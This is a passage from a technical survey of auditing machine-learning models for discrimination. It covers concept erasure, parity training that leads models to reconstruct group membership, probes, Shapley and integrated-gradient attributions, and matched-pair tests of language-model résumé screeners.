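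The paper also shows that the condition is equivalent to statistical parity for every linear classifier built on the activations. Parity here means equal average scores, so approval rates can still differ once a lender applies a cut-off. If half of group A score 0.4 and half 0.6, while half of group B score 0.1 and half 0.9, both groups average 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves nobody in group A and half of group B.

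A small example shows what else can survive. Suppose 80 of 100 people in group A would repay and 20 of 100 in group B. A network has two activations, one that is 1 for repayers and one that is 1 for group A. Erasing group with LEACE leaves a single quantity, repayment − 0.6 × group:

| | Would repay | Would not repay | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Group B | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

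The two groups have the same average value, so a linear probe does not detect group membership. But each of the four kinds of applicant has a different value, so a nonlinear probe could identify every applicant's group correctly. A linear probe could do the same if applied only to repayers, whose value is 0.4 in one group and 1 in the other.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is general. If group is linearly unreadable both among repayers and among non-repayers, then the group with more repayers must have the higher average, unless the activations no longer separate repayers from non-repayers. This is the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds, but inside the network. They found the same pattern in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients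 with the same diagnosis. The erasure had looked successful because inferring the tube from the network's features was less accurate overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

A common audit checks for erasure by fully training a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. The probe performs at chance on that data by construction, so the result shows only that the formula works and doesn't prove erasure.

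### Parity training and hidden group membership

Developers often try to equalise outcomes by using group membership during training and withholding it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this strongly pushes the model to reconstruct group membership from other features. If a lender must approve a fixed share of each group, the most accurate choice is to approve the people in each group who are most likely to repay, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. A model without the group column can approach this rule only by inferring group. If some calculation g(x) recovers group perfectly from the record x, the model can reproduce any rule f(x, group) by computing f(x, g(x)), even though it never receives group as an input.

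When the other features only partly reveal group membership, the model uses stereotypical traits as a proxy for it. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had always hired on work experience. Women averaged about 5 years of experience and men 11. Hair length was in the data but had never affected hiring. A classifier trained to equalise hiring rates nearly did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, and it accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them hired.

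They saw the same thing in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme, after changing a quarter of the admitted women to rejections to simulate past bias. Gender was hard to guess from these records. A classifier rated a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time, where 50% is chance. The parity-trained model rejected 43 people whom an ordinary model admitted, including five women whose records looked more typical of men. Using a different cut-off for each sex was equally accurate, gave slightly better parity, and preserved the order of applicants within each sex.

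### Two heads and one network

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, looked for this reconstruction inside real networks. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". Taking nine labels, they made 72 pairs in which one label was the target to predict and another played the part of the protected attribute. For each pair they trained a standard image network, ResNet50, at 12 settings of λ in

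total loss = prediction loss + λ × (average score in one group − average score in the other)²

A larger λ pushes the network harder towards demographic parity. After training, each network was frozen and a linear probe was trained to predict the protected attribute from its last layer. A larger λ went with a more accurate probe in 71 of the 72 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. For networks that predicted "attractive", the accuracy of the probe for sex rose by more than eight percentage points, to 98%.

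That result concerns encoding. To get at use, they built a network that adjusts for group openly. It has two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer. Head f predicts the target, head g predicts the group, and the decision depends on whether

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ g(x) + a₂

is above zero. If g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a man needs f to exceed −a₁ − a₂ and a woman needs f to exceed −a₂, so F has a separate cut-off for each sex. Both heads are weighted sums of the same activations. Adding them gives one weighted sum, and the finished network has the same layout as any other. Someone inspecting its design would find no group input and no second head.

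Lohaus and colleagues could choose a₁ and a₂ to reproduce the decisions of the parity-trained networks about as closely as retraining those networks with a new random seed did. Subtracting a multiple of the group head from a parity-trained network also recovered the decisions of an ordinary one, again about as closely as another seed would. The parity-trained network for "attractive" therefore behaved like the ordinary network plus a correction for sex.

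Finally, they replaced each person's g with the median value for the other sex. In the networks closest to parity, this reversed about 30% of the decisions on "attractive", while retraining with a new seed changed roughly 7%. In a different network, trained by a different method that alters the labels to equalise them across groups, the replacement changed up to 35% of decisions. For "smiling", where training had only narrowed the gap in rates from about 15 to 10 percentage points, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

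These numbers are indirect evidence, which matters for anyone citing them in an audit. Lohaus and colleagues swapped the group signal in the two-headed imitation and never edited the parity-trained network itself, so the inference depends on how closely the imitation matches that network. Since even two runs with different seeds give different results for some people, they accept that they can't name a particular person who lost out because of sex. They also don't expect the finding to hold for methods that train the last layer to contain no information about group. Sex is also easy to see in a photograph, whereas a network would have had far less to reconstruct in the admissions data.

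### Corrections that lean on irrelevant features

Something similar happens in simple models of tabular data. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) generated data in which only one feature, X2, affected the outcome. X2 had a correlation of 0.5 with group. They gradually raised the correlation between group and another feature, X1, which had no effect on the outcome. As that correlation rose, models trained to satisfy demographic parity or equalized odds relied more and more on X1. Subtracting X1 can help a model close the gap between groups while keeping much of the information in X2. If X1 and X2 vary equally and correlate equally with group, for example, X2 − X1 doesn't correlate with group at all. But two applicants with the same X2 and different X1 then get different scores, even though X1 doesn't affect the outcome.

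Deleting the group column also strengthens proxies. In one example, a model is trained without the race column on interest rates set by a biased loan officer. The model shifts part of race's influence onto postcode, in proportion to the correlation between the two. One proposed remedy is to train the model with the protected attribute included and then average its output over the attribute's possible values, so that other features don't pick up the attribute's influence.

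Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), whose group defined procedural fairness as similar reasoning about similar people, found the same pattern in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*. They trained small networks on seven data sets, using three methods to equalise approval rates. The gaps in rates shrank, but the attributions for similar people in the two groups remained clearly different. In two data sets where the attributions had been fairly similar, the training made them less so. Under ordinary training, the protected attribute had usually helped the advantaged group or neither group. After the equalising training, it helped the disadvantaged group, which offset the advantage in the data.

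They also did the reverse, training models for similar attributions. Average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 83.5%, and the average gap in rates narrowed from 19 to 12 percentage points, though in the COMPAS data it widened from 24 to 26. These models received the protected attribute as an input, so they did not have to reconstruct it as the image networks did. The evidence also comes from attributions, whose reliability would have to be established separately.

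These studies make a good case that training for parity often leads a model to use group membership or a proxy for it. They don't settle whether that use is wrong. If past discrimination lowered one group's recorded success, correcting for it may bring decisions closer to what people deserve, as subtracting the group effect did for drivers of red cars. Lipton and colleagues prefer an open cut-off for each group to a hidden one, because policymakers can see it and argue about it. Lohaus and colleagues think the hidden kind would be unlawful in many American settings. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act forbids different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, even as a remedy, and Lohaus and colleagues call for the law to change.

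### When the metric improves and the representation does not

In the cases above, equalising the outcome put more group information into the model. In other cases, researchers have found that a correction improved a bias metric but left most of the group information in place.

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A popular correction removed the direction that separates "he" from "she", so that "nurse" ended up equally close to both, and the standard measure of bias dropped. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words with the strongest male bias before the correction and the 500 with the strongest female bias, and used an algorithm to sort their corrected embeddings into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words. "Nurse", for example, was still close to "receptionist" and other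 words with the same stereotype.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) studied this question in full language models. They trained models to guess occupations from biographies and to resolve pronouns, using training data altered to reduce gender bias. They then used description-length probing to measure how easily gender could be extracted. Some models did better on bias metrics even though gender remained easy to extract. When they kept the inner layers and retrained only the final classifier, bias could return. A lender who buys such a model and retrains its last layer on its own records could therefore bring back a bias that the seller's tests no longer detected.

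### Race in X-rays

Evidence that a model encodes group membership does little by itself to show that the model uses it, as work on medical images illustrates. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya and colleagues (2022) trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays and other scans, which radiologists can't do by eye. Given X-rays of two random patients, one from a racial group and one from outside it, the networks rated the first as more likely to belong to that group 91% to 99% of the time. Body mass index, breast density and the mix of diseases predicted race far less well, so they could not account for the result.

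If race is that easy to read from the image, a network trained only to detect disease may encode it without using it. Glocker and colleagues (2023) examined such networks in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They concluded that training a new output layer to read race from a frozen disease network does not establish that the network uses race to detect disease. They compared the directions in which disease and race vary inside the network, and rebalanced the test data so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Rebalancing removed part of the gap in error rates. That part reflected who was in the test set, and the rest could have several causes, including use of race. Brown and colleagues came closer to testing whether a network uses group membership by retraining networks to vary how strongly they encoded it and measuring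 how the gap changed.

### A good map that the model hardly consults

Robbani's *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) is the most detailed recent comparison of what a model encodes with what it uses. People increasingly ask language models to answer surveys as members of a given group, but the answers barely differ between groups. Robbani wanted to know whether the model lacks information about the group or fails to use it.

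The survey data came from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and covered 169 demographic cells, each combining two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. For every two cells of the same type, Robbani measured how differently the people in them answered. He then gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, prompts that described each cell, and measured how far apart the cells were at 1,089 locations inside the model. Of these, 1,024 were attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. The two sets of distances correlate at a location if cells whose members answered more differently also tend to be farther apart there.

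Searching 1,089 locations will turn up a good match by luck, so Robbani chose locations using part of the data and scored them on the rest. The correlations still reached 0.63 for combinations of age and party and of education and income, but were only 0.21 to 0.32 for race and religion. One attention head matched the survey significantly for all six types of cell.

Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the model's predicted answers by about 0.004 on average. This was less than 2% of the predictions' error, which was their distance from the real answers (about 0.37). On one question, the real answers of two age groups differed by 11 points, while the model's predictions for them differed by 1.7. In a version of the model trained to follow instructions, replacing the identity changed the predictions by 3.9% of their error.

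Robbani also copied activations from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another, for all 32 heads of a layer at once. Only one effect, for race and political ideology, remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The internal map there was among the least accurate, and the copying recovered 42% of the small shift that a full swap of identity produces. For race and religion, copying only the head that had matched the survey in all six types moved the answers the wrong way in all 12 pairs of groups. An auditor who chose that head because of its correlation and edited it to correct the model would have made the answers worse.

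The experiments on use cover one model and edit one layer at a time, so a second copy of the information elsewhere could mask an effect. With only six types of cell, they also can't rule out a moderate link between the quality of the map and its use. The firmest result is the small effect of swapping the whole identity, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about where the model stores the information. The swap is a matched-pair test, and a small effect would be good news for a lender but is a defect for someone who wants the model to imitate a population.

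### When a probe finds a protected attribute

If a probe can read race from a loan network at 95% accuracy, an auditor has reason to investigate but not yet to make an accusation. That accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. If a probe reads race just as well from the raw application data, the network may only be passing its inputs along. If a control probe does well on random labels, the probe may be learning the labels itself rather than reading race from the network. The auditor should also probe separately among people who repaid and people who didn't, because a single probe on everyone can miss a racial difference that is clear within each set, or pick up one that comes only from unequal repayment rates.

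To test whether the lender's model uses the race it encodes, an auditor can change the encoded race in the model itself and count the decisions that change. Testing an imitation of the model, like the one with two heads, gives weaker evidence. The count means little unless the auditor compares it with the number of decisions that change under random edits of the same size and the number that change when the developer retrains the model with a new seed. If the edit changes thirty per cent of decisions and the comparisons change seven per cent, the effect is hard to dismiss. If no decisions change, the auditor has learned only that this edit at this layer had no effect for these applicants. *Refit the Probe* states this limit in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". The network may hold the same information in another direction or use it in another layer. If the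 auditor can also change race or its signals in the input, they can check the results of the two tests against each other.

If decisions change, the auditor must still find out who gains and why. The reason may be a medical difference, a deliberate correction or an inherited prejudice. The activations look much the same in each case, but the developer's records help distinguish these reasons. A model trained for demographic parity is worth testing for use of group membership even when its approval rates match, since the training that equalised them may also have taught it to tell the groups apart.

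Developers shouldn't have to erase every readable attribute, because nearly every network that reads X-rays would fail that requirement. Erasure can also remove useful information about the task while leaving group membership readable by other means. It is better to treat an attribute that is encoded but unused like the second calculation in Rule 4, recording it and testing it again whenever the lender retrains or compresses the model.

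## Comparing feature attributions between groups

A probe can show that a loan network encodes sex, and editing the activations can show whether the network's decisions depend on it. Rule 2 is objectionable because of how much income or tenure counted in each group, which neither method measures. Attribution methods divide a model's output for one applicant among the features on that applicant's record. Several researchers have proposed defining equal treatment of two groups as attributions that do not depend on group.

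### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features. Let N be the set of all p features, and let val(T) be the model's expected output for someone who knows only the applicant's features in the set T. The Shapley value of feature j is

S_j = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ val(T ∪ {j}) − val(T) ]

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out j. The second bracket is the change in the expected output on learning feature j after the features in T. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in T come before j. S_j is therefore the average change that feature j makes, over every order in which one could learn the features.

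Suppose a lender approves only people with both a steady income and long tenure, who are 34% of the applicants in the loan table. For an applicant with both, the expected output starts at 0.34. Learning about income first raises it to 0.50, because half of all applicants have long tenure, and learning about tenure then raises it to 1. In the other order, tenure makes the first step and income the second. Income's Shapley value is the average of 0.16 and 0.50, or 0.33, and tenure's is the same. Together they make 0.66, which is 1 − 0.34. Shapley values always add up in this way:

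S_1 + … + S_p = f(x) − E[f(X)]

There are two ways to calculate val(T). The interventional version draws the unknown features from the whole population, as in the example. The observational version draws them from people who share the known features. Rule 1 ignores tenure. For an applicant with both advantages, the interventional version gives 0.5 to income and nothing to tenure. The observational version gives 0.41 to income and 0.09 to tenure, because people with long tenure are more likely to have a steady income.

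The choice between the interventional and observational versions can determine whether an auditor notices that Rule 3 approves group A on declared income and group B on payroll deposits. Suppose these are the only two features, and the auditor explains each group's rule separately. For an approved applicant, the interventional version gives 0.5 to declared income in group A and 0.5 to payroll deposits in group B, so the difference shows up before any freelancer applies. The observational version cannot distinguish two features that agree for everyone on file, so it gives each of them 0.25 in both groups, and the auditor sees no difference.

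### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients start from a baseline record b, such as the average applicant:

IG_j(x; b) = (x_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j (b + α(x − b)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the record moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. The integral averages the output's sensitivity to feature j along this line, and the factor in front is the total change in feature j. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b).

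If the model is a weighted sum of its features, its sensitivity to feature j is the weight w_j everywhere, so the attribution is w_j(x_j − b_j), where b_j is the feature's baseline value. The interventional Shapley value is w_j times the difference between x_j and its average, so the two methods agree when the baseline is the average record.

Attribution methods can give different results for the same model. For example, if a model computes f = x₁ × x₂² and an applicant has both features equal to 1, the output is 1. With a baseline of zero, Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each feature, while integrated gradients attribute 1/3 to the first and 2/3 to the second. Both are correct, because the two methods define a feature's contribution differently. Wang and colleagues found that their procedural fairness metric gave nearly the same results with Shapley values, integrated gradients and a third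 method. But they made this comparison only on logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum through a single curve, so large differences between the methods were unlikely.

### Equal treatment as equal attributions

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, define equal treatment as

S(f, X) ⊥ A

where S(f, X) is the list of a person's Shapley values and ⊥ means statistical independence. Someone who sees only the attributions should learn nothing about the person's group. Rule 2 fails. If group is one of the model's inputs, an applicant with a steady income and short tenure has a Shapley value for income of 0.375 in group A and 0.125 in group B.

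The definition implies demographic parity. A person's Shapley values add up to the model's output minus a constant, so the attributions determine the output. If the attributions are independent of group, so is anything calculated from them, including the output.

Attributions must be independent of group membership jointly, not just one feature at a time. Suppose f = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and one group is everyone whose two features are equal and the other is everyone else. Each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in the first group scores 0 and everyone in the second scores 1 or −1. Mougan and colleagues use this example to argue against an earlier method that compared average attributions one feature at a time.

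Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment in this sense, because differences in attributions between groups can cancel out in the total score. In the paper's example, the model is f = x₁ + x₂. In the first group, x₁ follows a normal distribution around 2, and x₂ is spread evenly between −3 and −1. In the second group, the two features swap distributions. The total has the same distribution in both groups, so the model satisfies demographic parity. Each feature averages zero over the two groups combined, so its attribution equals its value. As a result, x₁ usually raises scores in the first group and always lowers them in the second.

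To test a real model, Mougan and colleagues split the data into three parts. They train the model on the first. On the second, they calculate the model's attributions and train a classifier, the "inspector", to guess people's group from them. On the third, they measure how often the inspector rates a random member of one group as more likely to belong to that group than a random member of the other. Under equal treatment this happens half the time, and a statistical test shows whether the result differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain.

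They tried this on 10,000 simulated people. The inspector detected when the outcome depended on a feature related to group. When it didn't, the inspector's score stayed near 0.5, while a classifier trained on the raw inputs raised a false alarm. On American census data, attributions revealed people's race better than predictions did. For a model of whether young adults had stayed at the same address, the inspector scored between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on which groups were compared. Switching between interventional and observational Shapley values made almost no difference, although they checked this only for linear models.

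An inspector that beats chance does not prove that the model treats groups differently. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a thesis by one of Mougan's co-authors, claims that it does. But the model x₁ + x₂ applies one rule to everyone, and its attributions differ between groups only because people's features do. In any weighted sum, each attribution is a rescaled copy of its feature, so the inspector predicts group from the features that the model uses. Even Rule 1 would fail this test if steady incomes were more common in one group.

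Because the definition implies demographic parity, it is also open to Hardt and colleagues' objection that even a perfect predictor fails when the groups repay at different rates. Mougan and colleagues illustrate their idea with blind peer review of papers from Germany and the United Kingdom, but reviewers who judged only quality would violate the definition if one country's papers were better on average. The definition works best as a stricter parity test, which also detects differences in attributions that cancel out.

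### Same outcome, different reasoning

Comparing similar people is one way to avoid blaming the model for differences between groups. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2025) does this in four steps.

They first choose a set of "financial" features that reflect ability to repay, are legal to use and are not strong proxies for group membership. For each person, they then find the closest match in the other group, measuring distance on the standardised financial features. The match must have the same true outcome, so they compare a woman who repaid with a man who repaid.

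Next they calculate integrated gradients for both people from a shared baseline, the average record of people with the first person's group and outcome. They show why the baseline should be shared with an example in which one applicant earns $60,000 in a group that averages $50,000, and the matched applicant earns $62,000 in a group that averages $55,000. With separate baselines, the attributions to income would be 10 units for the first applicant and 7 for the second, even though the second earns more and the model gives income the same weight for everyone. With the first group's average as the baseline for both, the attributions are 10 and 12.

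The third step is the score. They rescale each person's list of attributions, g for the person and g̃ for the match, to length 1 and take half the distance between them:

score = ½ ‖ g/‖g‖ − g̃/‖g̃‖ ‖ = ½ √(2(1 − cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The score is 0 if both lists point in the same direction and 1 if they point in opposite directions.

Finally, they sort people into four classes by whether the pair gets the same prediction and whether the attributions are similar. They are most concerned about people with the same prediction but different attributions, whom they call "Regime B" and describe as victims of hidden bias. The size of this class depends on the threshold for counting attributions as different, which the mathematics does not determine.

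They compared ordinary neural networks, five existing fairness methods and a network trained to reduce both the new score and the gap in error rates. The table shows some of the results. The equalized-odds gap is the difference between groups in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Data | Method | Equalized-odds gap | Same outcome, different reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
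| German Credit | Ordinary training | 0.210 | 68% |
| German Credit | Adjusted cut-offs | 0.182 | 92% |
| German Credit | New score | 0.018 | 17% |
| Adult Income | Ordinary training | 0.124 | 68% |
| Adult Income | Adjusted cut-offs | 0.351 | 92% |
| Adult Income | Training under a fairness constraint | 0.048 | 93% |
| Adult Income | New score | 0.062 | 1% |
| US mortgages, 2024 | Ordinary training | 0.006 | 51% |
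| US mortgages, 2024 | New score | 0.008 | 1% |
| Simulated applicants | Ordinary training | 0.049 | 39% |
| Simulated applicants | New score | 0.019 | 30% |

The Adult Income data set, drawn from the 1994 census, is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. Training under a fairness constraint cut the gap between men and women to 0.048, but 93% of people ended up in the class with the same outcome and different reasoning. Training on the new score reduced that share to 1%. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods for equalising outcomes leave hidden bias in place and can make it worse.

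### Where the large shares come from

Much of the German Credit evidence does not support this conclusion. On that data set, the five fairness methods had equalized-odds gaps of 0.14 to 0.34, and only two had smaller gaps than ordinary training. Models with such gaps are not examples of fair outcomes produced by unfair reasoning, because their outcomes are not fair. The data set also has only 1,000 people, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

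The rise from 68% to 92% can also be explained more simply by a change in predictions, without any change in attributions. Under ordinary training, about 92% of people already had attributions that differed from their match's. The predictions agreed for 68% and differed for the other 24%. A method that makes predictions agree moves that 24% into the class with the same outcome and different reasoning, even if their attributions stay the same. Popoola and Sheppard notice this and count it as harm, because outcome tests can no longer detect the different reasoning. But the average difference score barely changed, at 0.56 under ordinary training and between 0.54 and 0.56 under the fairness methods.

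On Adult Income, the average score rose from 0.48 to 0.60 under the fairness constraint. It rose just as much with adjusted cut-offs, which is odd because that method changes only how a finished model's outputs become decisions. The method also aims to equalise error rates, yet it left a gap almost three times as large as ordinary training did. Some of the increase may therefore come from how the researchers applied these methods or calculated the attributions.

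Germino, Zhao and colleagues warn in *Explanation Difference* that a model trained on the new score can look fair by giving everyone the same prediction. When they trained networks only to reduce differences in attributions between groups, this method ranked last of nine at telling positive cases from negative ones.

Something similar probably happened on German Credit. Popoola and Sheppard trained one version on accuracy and the new score, without any term for equal error rates. Its equalized-odds gap was exactly zero, which they read as a sign that consistent reasoning promotes equal outcomes. Its F1 score, a measure that combines precision with the true positive rate, was 0.8235. In this data set 70% of people are good credit risks, so a lender who approved everybody would have a precision of 0.7, a true positive rate of 1 and an F1 score of

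2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.8235

with no gap between the groups.

The Adult Income result is sounder, because the network trained on the new score still separated high earners from low earners almost as well as the ordinary one. The mortgage data best support the general claim, because the ordinary network already had a gap of only 0.006 there, yet half of the people had attributions that differed from their match's. It is still uncertain whether those differences come from the model or from the people.

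### One rule, two applicants

A model can apply the same rule to two applicants and still give them different attributions, because their strengths differ. Suppose a model scores everyone by adding two features, x₁ + x₂, with a baseline of zero. One applicant has the record (3, 1), and the matched applicant in the other group has (1, 3). Both score 4, and each applicant's attributions are the same as their record. The cosine of the angle between the two lists of attributions is 6/10, so the difference score is ½√0.8, or about 0.45. This is close to the average of 0.48 for the ordinary network on Adult Income.

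Popoola and Sheppard reply that people with different records will produce some difference even under a fair model, but that the quality of the match limits its size. Their theorem on shared baselines doesn't settle the matter. It assumes that the model's sensitivity to each feature is constant, so the difference in attributions for feature k is (x_k − x̃_k) × ∂f/∂x_k, where x̃_k is the match's value. The shared baseline removes one source of error but leaves the difference between two people's records, multiplied by a weight that is the same for both.

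Closely matched records do not always give a small score, either. The records (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) are much closer together than (3, 1) and (1, 3), but their attributions are at right angles and the score is 0.71. Rescaling every list of attributions to length 1 magnifies small differences between people near the baseline, which is an average record.

The larger problem is that the matching covers only some features, while the score covers them all. On Adult Income, the researchers left education and marital status out of the matching as possible proxies for sex. A woman with a degree could therefore be paired with a man who left school early, provided their working hours, occupation and capital gains were similar. Even if the model uses education in the same way for both, their attributions will differ, however closely they match on the other features. Training on the score then rewards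 the model for relying on features that the pairs share. That may be sensible if education is an unfair basis for predicting income, but it is a decision about which features to use. The difference in attributions is not evidence that the model judged men and women by different rules.

For their simulated data, Popoola and Sheppard generated outcomes from ten financial features unrelated to group, so there was little reason for a network to treat the groups differently. With the ordinary network, 39% of people still fell into the class for hidden bias. With ten features and 10,000 people, even a person's nearest match will often have somewhat different features.

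Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty. They built a model for German Credit from features weakly correlated with sex, so it should count as fair. It scored 0.525 on their metric, where 1 is the best possible score, while similar models for eight other data sets scored at least 0.94. They traced the low score to poor matches among the 200 people in the test data. When they searched all 1,000 people for matches, the score rose to 0.708.

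### Comparing sets of people, or changing only the group

Wang and colleagues use a metric that is less sensitive to chance mismatches within individual pairs. They select 100 pairs of similar people, compare the two sets of attributions as a whole, and compute a p-value, the probability that randomly reassigning people between the sets would produce a difference at least as large. They call a model unfair if the p-value is 0.05 or less. If one pair has records (3, 1) and (1, 3) and another has the reverse, the two sets are identical and the difference disappears. A systematic mismatch, such as more education in one group at every level of income, would remain. A high p-value also means only that the test did not detect a difference among 100 pairs.

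On the COMPAS reoffending data, an ordinary network given race as an input got 0.619, which counts as fair. Yet its rate of predicting reoffending differed by 24 percentage points between African-American defendants and others. This is the reverse of Rule 2, because similar people had similar attributions but the groups had unequal rates overall.

Germino and colleagues avoid the matching problem by copying each person's record and changing only the protected attribute. Their measure adds up the absolute differences between the two records' Shapley values. For the model x₁ + x₂, the measure is correctly zero because both records have the same x₁ and x₂.

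They ranked methods by this measure on nine data sets. Two of the five fairness methods did worse on average than an ordinary network, and the other three did better, so equalising outcomes does not always make attributions diverge. In one trial on law student data, a method almost perfectly equalised the predicted rates of passing the bar exam, partly by lowering men's scores because of their sex. Its attribution difference was 0.43, compared with 0.03 for a network trained for accuracy, equal rates and similar attributions together. That network's gap in predicted rates was less than 0.3 percentage points.

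Like other tests that change only the group label, this measure can't detect whether a model infers the group from other features. If the model doesn't receive sex as an input, the two records are identical and the measure is zero, however accurately the model infers sex. Popoola and Sheppard also object that changing one attribute without changing the features that usually go with it can produce a record of a person who is unlikely to exist.

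### Two computations with the same attributions

Shapley values and integrated gradients depend only on a model's function from inputs to outputs, although both are meant to reveal its reasoning. Shapley values are calculated only from the model's outputs on different records, and integrated gradients from how the output responds to small changes in the input. Two models with the same output for every possible record therefore get the same attributions from either method.

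Rule 1 and Rule 4 show this. For group B, Rule 4 computes income + tenure − tenure, so its sensitivity to tenure is 1 − 1 = 0 and the attribution to tenure is zero, as in Rule 1. An auditor who compared attributions between groups would therefore not learn that Rule 4 uses two calculations. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which proposed integrated gradients, calls this property implementation invariance and treats it as desirable, since an explanation of a model's behaviour should not depend on how somebody wrote the program.

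Attributions can provide evidence about whether two groups face the same decision rule, but not about whether the model computes that rule the same way for both. Attributions can differ even between models that make the same yes-or-no decisions, because auditors usually explain the underlying scores, and scores of 0.6 and 0.9 may both lead to approval.

FAIRER, a method that Tianlin Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, compares how strongly a network's internal units influence its results for each group, and trains the network to make those influences similar. Such a comparison could in principle distinguish Rule 4 from Rule 1, although someone would still have to decide which differences between units matter.

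### What similar attributions leave open

If attributions matched perfectly for every pair, the auditor still could not conclude that the two groups face the same rule. Suppose a lender's score depends on how many credit cards a person has:

score = 1 − (cards − 3)² / 10

The baseline is an applicant with two cards, who scores 0.9. An applicant with four cards also scores 0.9, so the attribution to cards is zero. But closing one card would raise this applicant's score to 1, and opening another would lower it to 0.6. An attribution accounts for the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's, and need not reflect how the score would change if the applicant's record changed.

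Suppose the lender uses this formula for group B and gives everyone in group A a score of 0.9. If all the applicants on file have two or four cards, their scores and attributions from this baseline are the same in both groups. But an applicant with five cards would score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. Comparing integrated gradients for the applicants on file would not reveal this rule, just as comparing matched pairs on file does not reveal Rule 3.

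Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models such as neural networks, some attribution methods can in the worst case do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output. The result covers methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and a reference value, and whose attributions for the sum of two models are the sum of the attributions for each. Attributions for a simple credit model may still be quite informative, but an auditor who relies on attributions needs some reason to think they are informative for the model in question.

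Developers can also hide a model's discrimination from its explanations. Popoola and Sheppard conclude in their survey that explanations calculated only from a model's inputs and outputs cannot be used to certify procedural fairness.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found that when an auditor has a specific question, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can answer it better than attributions do. For the lender with the credit card formula, the auditor would submit the same record with one to ten cards, once for each group. Attributions are most useful for choosing such tests. An application form may have hundreds of fields, and if income has large attributions in group A and almost none in group B, the auditor knows to vary income first. The resulting changes in the model's decisions show whether it applies different rules to the two groups or the groups only have different incomes.

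## Language models: matched-pair tests and interventions on internal activations

An auditor can change an applicant's group in a table of features by editing one column. A language model that screens job applications reads free text, where a name, a college or a way of writing can reveal the applicant's group. Auditors of these models have borrowed a method from the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent American employers identical résumés under typically Black or typically white names and compared how often the employers replied. An auditor can give a language model the same résumé under different names as often as needed. Researchers who have the model's weights can also change its activations and see whether the gap in its responses to the names disappears.

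### What else changes with a name

A first name suggests social class, age and national origin as well as race and sex, and some names appear far more often than others in a model's training text. If a model selects Tamika for an interview and rejects Todd on the same résumé, the name caused the different outcomes, but the test doesn't show which of these features of the name mattered.

A college conveys even more about an applicant than a first name does. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymous résumés about an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). They chose colleges from the same cities and of similar standing, but a model that favored one of them might still be responding to prestige, which an employer could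 defend more easily than a preference for a first name.

Matched pairs are even harder to construct for dialect, because somebody has to write the second version and that person's choices become part of the test. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and another beginning "I am so happy". Sociolinguists call this a matched-guise test. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), a study of housing decisions, used a language model to translate 260 sentences into two Nigerian varieties of English and had two native speakers check them. Such sentences reflect what a model has learned about Nigerian English, which may differ from how Nigerians write.

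Hofmann and colleagues also ran their tests on unmatched tweets, because two real applicants who write in different dialects usually write about different things as well. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann's objection to matched pairs applies here in practice. Changing only a name keeps almost everything else equal, but a name captures little of what belonging to a group involves. Dialect captures more of it, although more other things vary with dialect.

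### A gap that appears with a careers page

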